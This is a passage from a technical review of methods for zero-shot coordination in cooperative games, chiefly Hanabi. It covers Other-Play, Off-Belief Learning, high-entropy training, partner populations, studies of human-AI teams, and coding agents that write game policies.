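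Hanabi leaves out much of what made drop-in soccer difficult. Players see their partners' cards and every move without error, while a robot may lose sight of the ball or mistake its own position. Hanabi players don't have to walk, kick or avoid teammates, and in the two-player game they have at most 20 actions to choose from. A Hanabi program can also take as long as it needs to interpret a hint, whereas a soccer robot that stops to work out what a teammate intends may lose possession.

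## Training methods that avoid arbitrary conventions

Separate self-play runs settle on different conventions because the training objective does not favor one equally good convention over another. Several methods change the training so that independent runs produce compatible policies. The ten-lever game is the simplest test of these methods.

### The lever game

In the game devised by Hu and colleagues, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Matching earns 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Each self-play run settles arbitrarily on one of the nine 1-point levers, so agents from separate runs match with a probability of 9 × (1/9)² = 1/9. They earn about 0.11 points on average, about an eighth of what two players earn if both pull the tenth lever.

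A player can prefer the tenth lever without being confident that its partner will pull it. Suppose the partner pulls it with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. The tenth lever then earns $0.9q$ on average and each of the others earns $(1-q)/9$, so the tenth is better whenever $q$ exceeds about 0.11.

### Other-Play

Other-Play trains an agent with a copy of itself that uses different labels. If the agent has learned to pull "lever 3", the copy applies the same rule to a shuffled set of nine levers, so it may pull any of them.

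The shuffles have to be symmetries of the game, which are relabellings $\phi$ of the states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged:

$$\mathcal{P}(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(\mathbf{a})) = \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}), \qquad R(\phi(s), \phi(\mathbf{a})) = R(s, \mathbf{a}),$$

with a similar condition for the observations. Let $\Phi$ be the set of all such relabellings, and $\phi(\pi)$ the policy that does under the new labels what $\pi$ does under the old ones. Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play maximises

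$$J_{\text{OP}}(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right].$$

In the lever game, the symmetries permute the nine 1-point levers and leave the tenth fixed. Always pulling lever 3 scores 1 in self-play but only 1/9 under $J_{\text{OP}}$. Always pulling the tenth lever scores 0.9 under both, so Other-Play chooses it.

Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other cannot gain by using a different learning rule, and that no other stable pair of rules yields a higher reward. The proof assumes that labels carry no meaning the designers could use, but two people facing real levers might both pull the leftmost one.

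### Shuffling Hanabi's colours

Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 5! = 120 ways. At the start of every training game, each agent receives its own random relabelling, so the cards Alice knows as red may be blue to Bob. A convention such as "red means play your newest card" therefore fails in training, because Bob could hear Alice's red hint as any of the five colours.

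Card numbers are not interchangeable, since each pile is built from 1 up to 5 and the deck has more 1s than 5s. Number hints keep the same meaning from game to game, and most Other-Play agents learn to use them to indicate playable cards.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, an existing self-play method. They also tried an extra task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown. They trained twelve agents with each combination and ran 10,000 two-player games per pairing.

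| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points while barely lowering the self-play score. Card prediction alone raised the cross-play score slightly more, although it has nothing to do with symmetry, so broken colour symmetry was only part of the problem. The researchers think card prediction encourages agents to rely on what hints literally reveal.

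The shuffling does not remove private conventions that treat all colours alike. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which a partner that signals with numbers would not understand.

The designer also has to supply the symmetries. This is easy in Hanabi but can be difficult in games with less obvious structure. Forkel and colleagues mention a later algorithm that learns symmetries from the game, but it finds only approximate ones and may miss some. Treutlein and colleagues showed that even a complete list can leave several equally good policies that are incompatible with one another.

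### When a signal is worth the risk

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, use a small game called Cat and Dog to compare private signals with openly shared information. Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob does not. Alice has four options:

- turn a light on, which costs nothing
- leave the light off, which also costs nothing
- pay 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal
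- end the game for a reward of 1

If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal or decline to guess. A correct guess earns 10, a wrong guess loses 10, and declining earns 0.5.

Alice and Bob could agree that "on" means cat, or that it means dog. Let $p$ be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If he guesses, signalling earns on average

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10.$$

Removing the barrier always earns 10 − 5 = 5, so signalling is better only if $20p - 10 > 5$, or $p > 0.75$. Agents from separate self-play runs share a convention about half the time, so signalling earns them 0 on average, which is less than Alice would get by ending the game immediately.

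*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) also treats revealing the animal as the best choice without a shared convention, although many language models signal anyway. Other-Play can find this solution if the designer specifies that cats and dogs are interchangeable, while Off-Belief Learning finds it without that information.

### How Off-Belief Learning works

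An agent trained by Off-Belief Learning interprets past actions under one policy and expects future actions to follow another. The method has five steps:

1. The designer fixes a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually one that picks actions at random.
2. For each history $h^i$ that agent $i$ might have, the method calculates what the agent should believe about the hidden part of the game if $\pi_0$ had produced every past action. Call this belief $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid h^i)$, where $\tau$ is the full history of the game, including what the agent has not seen.
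3. The method values each action on the assumption that everybody will follow the new policy, $\pi_1$, from then on:

$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid h^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\cdot \mid h^i)}\left[R(s,a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\right].$$

Here $s$ is the current state in $\tau$, $\tau'$ is the history after the action, and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the expected reward from then on.
4. The new policy chooses each action with probability $\pi_1(a \mid h^i)$ proportional to $\exp(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid h^i)/T)$, so it favours actions with higher values. If the temperature $T$ is small, it almost always takes the best action.
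5. This is the level-one policy. To produce the level-two policy, the designer repeats the process with the level-one policy as the reference.

In Cat and Dog, suppose Bob sees the light on. A random Alice takes each of her four actions with probability 1/4 whichever animal she sees, so

$$P(\text{cat} \mid \text{on}) = \frac{\frac12 \cdot \frac14}{\frac12 \cdot \frac14 + \frac12 \cdot \frac14} = \frac12.$$

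A guess has an expected value of zero, so Bob declines. Alice can then expect 0.5 from either setting of the light, 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes the barrier. The light cannot acquire a private meaning at level one because it never changes Bob's belief. If Bob sees the animal, he knows what it is regardless of why Alice removed the barrier.

The same reasoning applies to Hanabi hints. In the earlier example, Alice says "red" and points to Bob's oldest card when the red pile needs a 2. A level-one Bob accepts that the card is red and estimates a 2/9 chance that it is playable, without considering why Alice gave that hint. If Alice wants him to be certain, she must also tell him the number.

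Level one differs from the best response to a random partner, which is the starting point of an older approach called cognitive hierarchies. A Bob who acts at random would waste the information even after seeing the animal, so removing the barrier would earn −5 + (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about −4.8, and Alice would end the game instead. Off-Belief Learning assumes that Bob will act sensibly in the future, which makes it worthwhile to inform him. In ten runs of each method, Hu and colleagues found that level-one agents trained with Off-Belief Learning earned 5 with every partner. Agents trained with cognitive hierarchies ended the game at level one and adopted arbitrary signals at higher levels.

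### Why every run should reach the same policy

Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given $\pi_0$ and $T$, there is only one possible $\pi_1$, so its conventions cannot depend on chance. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. The value of the last action depends only on the rewards and on beliefs that $\pi_0$ has already fixed. The value of the action before it also depends on how the last player will act, which is now settled, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier action.

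The proof covers games of limited length in which players take turns. If players act simultaneously, the designer can impose an order and hide the first player's choice from the second. This works poorly in the lever game because the second player assumes that the first pulled one of the ten levers at random, and so expects 0.1 points from a 1-point lever and only 0.09 from the tenth. With a small $T$, both players pick one of the nine 1-point levers at random and score 0.11 on average. Off-Belief Learning removes private signals, but it does not identify the option that stands out.

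Hanabi has too many possible histories to calculate beliefs exactly, so the researchers trained a neural network on games played by the reference policy to predict a player's own cards. During training, the method draws a possible hand from these predictions, simulates the partner's reply and learns from the result. The method requires a simulator that can continue the game from an imagined hand, and it is slow. Forkel and colleagues report that training six levels took more than 240 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 40 hours for an ordinary run.

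### How conventions return at higher levels

The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi over five runs of each method. The last two columns give scores with an agent that signals playable cards mainly by number and with one that signals them mainly by colour.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Number signals | Colour signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level one | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
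| Level two | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Level three | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Level four | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |

Level one averages almost 21 points without using conventions, so agents can score well using only the literal content of hints. These agents know both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they play. They know only the number of another 28%, but often any colour the card could have would be playable. They use many hint tokens, and when tokens run low late in the game, they sometimes risk a spare life by playing a card they know nothing about.

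Level-two agents interpret past actions as the choices of a level-one player, which are no longer random. A level-one player gives the colour first when knowing it would make a playable card more likely, and otherwise gives the number first. Its choice of hint therefore carries information beyond the literal content, and a level-two agent learns to use that information. Level three builds on the habits of level two. The agents develop conventions again, but separate runs derive them from the same starting point.

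Runs do not match perfectly. The gap between self-play and cross-play grew from 0.07 points at level one to 0.34 at level four, probably because small errors in the learned beliefs add up. In Cat and Dog, runs began to disagree at higher levels. A level-one Alice hardly ever uses the light, so small errors can determine what the light comes to mean.

Agents at higher levels also specialise in a particular style. Their scores with the colour-signalling partner rise at every level, while their scores with the number-signalling partner peak at level two. Other-Play agents average 22.81 with number signals but only 4.05 with colour signals. The 22.81 overstates how well they coordinate with unfamiliar partners, because the number-signalling partner came from one of the five Other-Play runs.

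The advantage over Other-Play was larger with three players, where each agent in cross-play came from a different run. Level four scored 23.38 in self-play and 23.02 in cross-play, while Other-Play scored 23.98 and 17.36.

### More randomness during training

Forkel and colleagues found a much simpler way to make separate runs agree. Many training algorithms, including PPO, add a small bonus for acting unpredictably so that the agent keeps exploring. The bonus is a coefficient $\alpha$ times the entropy of the policy,

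$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\log \pi(a \mid h),$$

which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Researchers usually keep $\alpha$ small.

The example of the robots that must swerve to the same side shows why a larger entropy bonus helps. Suppose each robot swerves right with probability $p$, and a safe pass scores 1. Swerving right succeeds with probability $p$ and swerving left with probability $1-p$, so swerving right has an advantage of $2p-1$. The entropy bonus pulls toward even odds with strength $\alpha \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. When $p$ is close to one half, this pull is about $4\alpha(p-\frac12)$, while the advantage is $2(p-\frac12)$.

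If $\alpha$ is below 0.5, a slight preference for swerving right grows. With $\alpha = 0.25$, it grows until the robots swerve right about 98% of the time. If $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the preference fades, and every run ends with $p = \frac12$.

Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Above it, training reaches the same team policy from any starting point, and this policy treats symmetric options alike even if the designer does not know the symmetries.

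The proof applies to policies that store a separate set of probabilities for every history and improve in infinitely small steps along the exact gradient. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to finite steps with noisy estimates, but the researchers found a mistake in the proof of the extension. They still believe the extension is true but now call it a conjecture. The theorem does not cover the neural networks used in Hanabi, so the evidence for using the method there is experimental.

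The bonus in the theorem affects only how the agent acts in its present situation, but some methods also reward an agent for reaching situations where it can act randomly later. In an example from the paper, this extra reward increases the incentive to adopt a convention.

A policy trained with a large bonus acts too randomly to score well, so after training the researchers make it greedy, meaning that it always takes its most probable action. If Alice's trained policy reveals the animal only slightly more often than it takes any other action, the greedy version reveals it every time.

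They tested this in Hanabi with two network designs. One has an ordinary memory. The other, which they call public-private, has a memory that holds only information all the players can see. The table gives self-play scores, then scores for agents from different training runs playing together.

| Players | $\alpha$ | Ordinary memory | Public-private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.49 / 24.46 |
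| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.66 / 24.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 24.55 / 24.30 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 / 21.27 | 23.73 / 23.59 |

With $\alpha = 0.01$, teams of four or five agents from different runs had scored about 0.3.

Other settings can undo the effect. PPO estimates how good each situation is, and another parameter controls how heavily training relies on these estimates. In one experiment with $\alpha = 0.05$, heavier reliance left the self-play score at 24.43 but lowered the score between agents from different runs to 7.94. The proposed explanation is that the estimates can favour one colour by accident and pass this preference on to the policy.

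The size of the improvement over ordinary training is also uncertain. Two sets of four runs used $\alpha = 0.01$ and apparently the same other settings, but their average scores when agents from different runs played together were 15.45 and 22.78. The scores with $\alpha = 0.05$ varied much less.

### Games in which high entropy fails

Forkel and colleagues also give examples in which their method misses the best solution. One is a version of Cat and Dog in which declining to guess earns Bob 1 and removing the barrier costs $c$. Suppose Bob, having seen the animal, names it correctly with probability $x$ and is otherwise wrong. Removing the barrier then beats ending the game when

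$$20x - 10 - c > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad x > \frac{11 + c}{20}.$$

If the barrier penalty is 3, Bob has to be right more than 70% of the time, and training with a suitable $\alpha$ finds the best policy. If the penalty is 8, he has to be right more than 95% of the time, but a bonus large enough to prevent private signals makes him act too randomly to reach that level. Alice therefore learns to end the game for a reward of 1, although they could get 2 if Bob were reliable. With a smaller bonus, the private signals return.

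Another counterexample resembles the lever game. Two players earn 3 if they both choose option A or both choose option B, 2 if they both choose C, and nothing otherwise. High-entropy training gives A and B equal probabilities and C a lower one. The greedy agents therefore choose between A and B and match half the time, earning 1.5 on average, although they could earn 2 by both choosing C. By the same reasoning, agents trained this way would average only 0.11 with the ten levers. Of the three methods, only Other-Play finds the lever that stands out.

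### Training with many partners

A designer can also allow arbitrary conventions but train the learner with a population of partners whose conventions differ, as in Fictitious Co-Play. As with a library of types, the population has to include a partner similar to the new one, but the number of possible conventions may be enormous.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee et al., 2026) demonstrates this coverage problem in a grid game in which all agents see everything. Four agents start in the same cell and have to reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 4! = 24 ways. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 in self-play and 236 with agents from other runs. The paper's method penalises the training partners for entering certain states, which forces them to find other ways of completing the task. Agents trained with this method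 scored 982 in self-play and 957 with agents from other runs.

Hanabi has far more than 24 conventions. Hu and colleagues also trained populations of Hanabi agents in their work on Other-Play, but the agents did poorly in cross-play. The researchers later realised that this approach was bound to fail in the lever game, because partners trained by self-play never pull the tenth lever, so the learner has no reason to try it. Even with a population that covers the other nine levers evenly, the learner scores an average of 0.11.

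Training with a population of partners is more useful when the learner can watch its partner and the partner was not designed to play with strangers. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ScaPT in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*. ScaPT reduces the computing resources a population needs by giving its members one shared network, with a small separate output module for each. It rewards the modules for choosing different actions in the same situation. The paper compares ScaPT with two other population methods, TrajeDi and MEP, using five training partners for each. The table gives two-player Hanabi scores for agents paired with agents from other runs of the same method, and with 40 agents trained by ordinary self-play methods.

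| Method | Between runs | With self-play agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| TrajeDi | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| MEP | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-Belief Learning scored best when agents from different training runs were paired, and worst when its agents were paired with self-play agents. This is a serious weakness for ad hoc teamwork, but Hui and colleagues go too far in concluding that the method lacks genuine zero-shot coordination ability, because the self-play agents had not been designed to work with strangers. ScaPT's lead over MEP is well within the margin of error.

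In five-player games with self-play agents, ScaPT's average score stopped rising once the partner population reached five. It averaged 6.2 with a population of two, 11.4 with five or eight, and 9.1 with fifteen, though the standard errors are too large to be sure of the final drop.

*PopGen* (2026) reduces the computation needed for large populations by using partners written as program code, and trains the learner more often with the partners it handles badly. The designer still has to decide which partners to include. Chirra and colleagues point out that it remains unclear how to build a population that covers the partners an agent is likely to meet.

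*ConventionPlay* (2026) defends training on a population of conventions, arguing that avoiding them is unrealistic with people. People do not always choose the option that stands out, and they often bring habits from earlier games. This is a good reason to prepare for conventions, but the training population may still not include the ones a new teammate uses.

### How the methods compare

Chirra and colleagues tested agents from several earlier papers under the same conditions in two-player Hanabi. They also tested programs written by coding agents that had received the game's rules but none of its conventions.

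| Method | Self-play | Between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 |
| High entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 |
| Off-Belief Learning, four levels | 24.12 | 23.76 |
| Off-Belief Learning, six levels | 24.35 | 24.32 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 |
| Program by GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.93 | 18.74 |

When agents from separate training runs are paired, those trained with high entropy score 0.67 points more than the original four-level agents. The six-level version, which Forkel and colleagues built on PPO, cuts that lead to 0.11 points. This difference matters little in practice, so the main advantage of high-entropy training is that it is simpler and faster. Agents with similar scores in these pairings can still play differently, and the four-level agents do much better than the high-entropy ones when paired with bots that imitate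 people.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) tests adding risk aversion to the training objective in a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three numbers. The risk-averse agents lost less performance in cross-play than agents trained with ordinary PPO. Both used an entropy coefficient of 0.001, a fiftieth of the value that worked well for Forkel and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show whether risk aversion would help when added to high-entropy training.

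The ranking changes in the card game Yokai. The table gives Chirra and colleagues' comparison for the nine-card version with perfect memory. They took the trained agents' scores from earlier work.

| Method | Self-play | Between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-Belief Learning, four levels | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
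| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 |

Other-Play did best among the trained agents here. Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Yokai only with an entropy bonus so large that the agents hardly learned to play.

The coding agents did better than every other method in Yokai, but in Hanabi they did better only than ordinary self-play agents paired across separate runs. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that updates beliefs over a long Hanabi game, whereas a neural network can learn to do so from billions of turns. The coding agents could test their programs only in self-play, but were told to make them work well with independently written partners. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes wrote alternative partners to check its own program against. Separate runs may also have made similar choices because the models drew on knowledge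 from earlier training, which agents trained from scratch do not have.

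## Playing Hanabi with people and with agreed conventions

A new partner in Hanabi may be an agent from another run of the same training method, an agent trained in some other way, or a person. Scores with the first kind of partner poorly predict scores with the other two. Chirra and colleagues tested how the trained two-player agents from their comparison play with two kinds of bot. One kind imitates recorded human games. The other is the Will-Hanabi bot, which Hanabi players wrote and which follows the H-group conventions used on hanab.live.

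| Training | Between runs | Bots that imitate people | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High entropy | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, four levels | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-Belief Learning, six levels | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

High-entropy training, which uses extra randomness to make separate runs agree, scores almost nine points more than ordinary self-play when agents from different runs play together. With bots that imitate people, it averages two points less than ordinary self-play, though that difference could be due to chance. The bots are capable players that average 23.80 and 21.05 with copies of themselves, so the low scores must come mostly from misunderstandings. A high score between runs means a method reaches compatible conventions every time, but the training does nothing to make those conventions match the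 ones people use.

Off-Belief Learning, which starts from the literal content of hints, scored highest with the imitating bots after four levels and almost five points lower after six. The two versions also use different learning algorithms, so the extra levels may not be the cause of the drop.

### People as partners

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, asked 29 adults to play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The participants did not know which program they were playing with, and the order varied. The researchers expected the Other-Play agent to score higher and participants to prefer it, because its training prepares it for unfamiliar partners.

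Scores with SmartBot and the Other-Play agent did not differig significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. At the end, participants compared the two programs on eight questions, including which one they trusted more and which one they felt understood them better. They favoured SmartBot on seven questions and were split on the eighth, about mental workload. Some people found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

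Three participants scored 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, but all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot. The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced judged the Other-Play agent more harshly than the ten novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents.

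With 87 games per program, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in scores. It also tested only one learned agent, so it could not show whether people dislike learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment, with 241 people, which suggests that they do not. Off-Belief Learning agents were among the best-rated teammates, and people rated the Other-Play agent about the same as SmartBot. Game score was again a weak predictor of which partner people preferred.

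Neither experiment shows how people would have rated a human partner under the same conditions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a design that includes this comparison. Its 94 participants each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based bot and two with a learned agent that had trained with that bot. The researchers used the participants' answers to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems.

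### Adapting over repeated games

People often play several games with the same partner, which gives an agent time to learn the partner's habits. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, measured how quickly trained agents do this. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up the points a learner $i$ misses over $T$ games with partner $j$:

$$R_T(i,j) = T\,C_j^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{ij}^t\right].$$

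Here $C_{ij}^t$ is the score in game $t$, and $C_j^*$ is the best score possible with that partner, which Nekoei and colleagues set at 25. A learner that scores 5, 10 and 15 in three games has a regret of 75 − 30 = 45, and so does one that scores 10 every time and never adapts. Because regret doesn't distinguish these two learners, Nekoei and colleagues also report the scores after set numbers of games.

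Researchers took agents trained with several methods and let each continue learning with five partners whose policies stayed fixed. The agents scored poorly with new partners at first. In one group, an Off-Belief Learning agent that scored 24 in self-play averaged 8, 9, 3 and 0 with agents trained with the four other methods.

The agents improved slowly and typically needed millions of games to adapt well. At 20 minutes a game, a million games with a person would take 38 years without a break. Agents trained by plain Q-learning, which treats the partner as part of the environment, mostly adapted as fast as Off-Belief Learning agents, but the Off-Belief Learning agents reached a higher final score.

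However, these agents could adapt only by retraining their networks, and none had been trained to adapt. An agent whose network stays fixed can also respond to a partner if its memory tracks what the partner does, as in LIAM. The experiment shows that ordinary retraining is far too slow for use with people, but it doesn't rule out faster methods.

### Bots built from human games

Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues used bots in place of human players in their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live and built two bots for two-player games and two for three-player games.

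First, a recurrent network learned to predict each player's next action from what that player had seen and done, a method called behavioural cloning. The resulting clones played poorly in unfamiliar situations. Playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%.

The recorded games may be part of the reason. Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the data. In the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, the lowest score is 13, so a clone has few examples of how people recover when a game goes badly.

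The researchers then trained the clones further in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi^{\text{bot}}\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPPO}}$ is the usual self-play loss, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the bot's action probabilities have moved from the clone's. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the bot closer to human play. After this step, each of the four bots scored zero in at most 0.34% of games.

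To check that the bots still played like people, the researchers tested them on human games they had kept out of training. The two-player bots' most likely action matched the human's 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for the clones. The researchers also measured how much players know about a card when they play it, on a scale from 0 (neither colour nor number) to 1 (both). The two-player bots scored 0.43 and 0.44, and people scored 0.44. Based on Hu and colleagues' figures, level-one Off-Belief Learning agents, which use no conventions, would score at least 0.74, so people evidently infer a lot from what a hint implies.

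The checks are encouraging but not conclusive. Two groups can know equally much about the cards they play and still give hints different meanings, and the extra self-play may have given the bots habits that no person has. Dizdarević and colleagues leave direct tests with people to later work. The games also come from a community that follows H-group conventions, so the bots represent experienced online players rather than Hanabi players in general.

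### The challenge and its first results

The challenge gives entrants only 3,079 human games, 1,858 of them with two players, to encourage methods that learn from little data. The bots stay on a server so that nobody can train against them. Entrants register their experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games. An optional second part tests how well an agent predicts human actions.

The table gives average scores with the bots. "Best response" means an agent trained with a clone as its partner.

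| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, four levels | none | 21.04 | – |
| Best response | released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone with extra self-play | released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with conventions | none | 9.91 | 14.62 |
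| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |

In the two-player game, the best method used no human data. But a best response to a clone trained on the full dataset scored 22.59, almost as much as the bots score with each other. The best-response method therefore works when it has enough games, and the difficulty is learning from a small sample.

Off-Belief Learning scores 21.04 here and 19.70 in the later comparison by Chirra and colleagues. The bots' own average also differs (22.76 here, 23.80 there), so the bots or the testing conditions probably changed between the two papers.

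DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, chose every move from a written description of the game. Adding a description of H-group conventions nearly doubled its average two-player score. Its median score was still 0, so it lost all its lives in at least half its games. It averaged about 20 or more in the rest. In the three-player game, the conventions made almost no difference. The researchers could run only 100 games with this model, so these averages are less precise than the others.

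### Policies written by coding agents

Chirra and colleagues used language models in a different way. The model writes a program before the game, and the program then plays without consulting the model. Each run went as follows:

1. The coding agent, which uses the standard programming tools from the model's maker, receives the rules, a template for the policy and a way to run test games. It has no internet access and cannot read the simulator's code.
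2. Its instructions are to score as highly as possible with partners that other agents will write independently. They warn against private conventions but suggest no strategy.
3. The agent writes a policy and tests it. The official test games pair the policy with itself, since no other agent's program is available.
4. It revises the policy, recording the reason for each change, for up to two hours.
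5. It submits the version it expects to do best with strangers, which need not be the one with the highest self-play score.

Each model did this six times in every game, starting from scratch each time with differently worded instructions. The researchers then ran 1,024 games for each pairing of the finished programs. The table gives scores in the kitchen game OvercookedV2, both in self-play and between runs. The second column gives the best between-run score of any trained method in the paper.

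| Layout | Best trained | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo, simple | 112 | 207 / 174 | 198 / 197 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo, wide | 62 | 185 / 162 | 202 / 193 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 149 / 129 | 139 / 130 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 83 | 152 / 133 | 147 / 130 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
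| Test-time, simple | 7 | 180 / 155 | 172 / 168 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 214 / 202 | 209 / 120 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

All four models beat every trained method on every layout. When paired, programs by different models also scored higher than the best trained methods do between their own runs. Pairs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 programs did best.

The test-time layouts are the most interesting because partners have to settle on a signal during play. In one program by GPT-6 Astra, the agent that knows the recipe places markers on counters and keeps a list of ways the cook might interpret them. When the cook starts a dish, the program first moves 15% of its belief back to the starting estimates, so it can recover if the cook changes its interpretation. It then multiplies its belief in each interpretation by 0.98 if that interpretation predicted the cook's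 ingredient, by 0.02 if it predicted the other ingredient and by 0.35 if it predicted no response. This applies Bayesian type recognition with decaying beliefs to private signals. If the markers change during cooking, the cook in turn concludes that it may be making the wrong dish.

Model ability mattered more than the programming tools. A policy that GPT-6 Astra wrote in one attempt, without testing, still beat the best trained method between runs in nine of ten games and layouts. Testing and revision helped further. Across three models, revised programs did better between runs than the first version submitted for testing in all 30 comparisons, and better than single-attempt programs in 25. Weaker models did much worse; GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, averaged only 8 and 4 between runs on the test-time layouts.

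The instruction to work with strangers also mattered. When the researchers asked for the highest self-play score instead, the stronger models invented private conventions. Their programs did better in self-play but had a wider gap between self-play and cross-play scores.

### What the models already knew

Language models' training data may include descriptions of these games, so Chirra and colleagues questioned four models about OvercookedV2 and Hanabi. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 layouts or describe any of their coordination problems. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six. None of the models could draw a layout exactly.

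GPT-6 Astra's ignorance is good but not conclusive evidence against simple memorisation. Its programs were among the best, but a model may use knowledge that it cannot recall on request. The researchers also designed two new layouts, which no model could have read about. The coding agents scored 45 to 69 between runs in Block Grid and 59 to 77 in Pipeline Cook. Ordinary self-play agents scored 31 and 36 between runs, although they beat the coding agents' scores in Block Grid when paired with themselves.

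These tests address knowledge of particular layouts, but broader shared knowledge is harder to rule out. Models trained on similar text may default to the same signals, such as marking the left counter for the first recipe. Pairing models from different companies does not remove this advantage, because their training data probably overlap. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge may help, but point out that people also rely on a common sense of what actions mean. Their defence is fair if the aim is to work with people, but the programs might have much more difficulty working with a partner that lacks this background.

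### Hanabi with written conventions

For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also gave the coding agents a copy of the H-group's Level 1 conventions. According to the group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a hint normally focuses on one card. If the hint touches the chop, which is the oldest card with no earlier hint, the focus is the chop. Otherwise, the focus is the leftmost (newest) of the newly hinted cards. The hint means either "play this card" or "save this card", and players can use a save hint only for a card on the chop.

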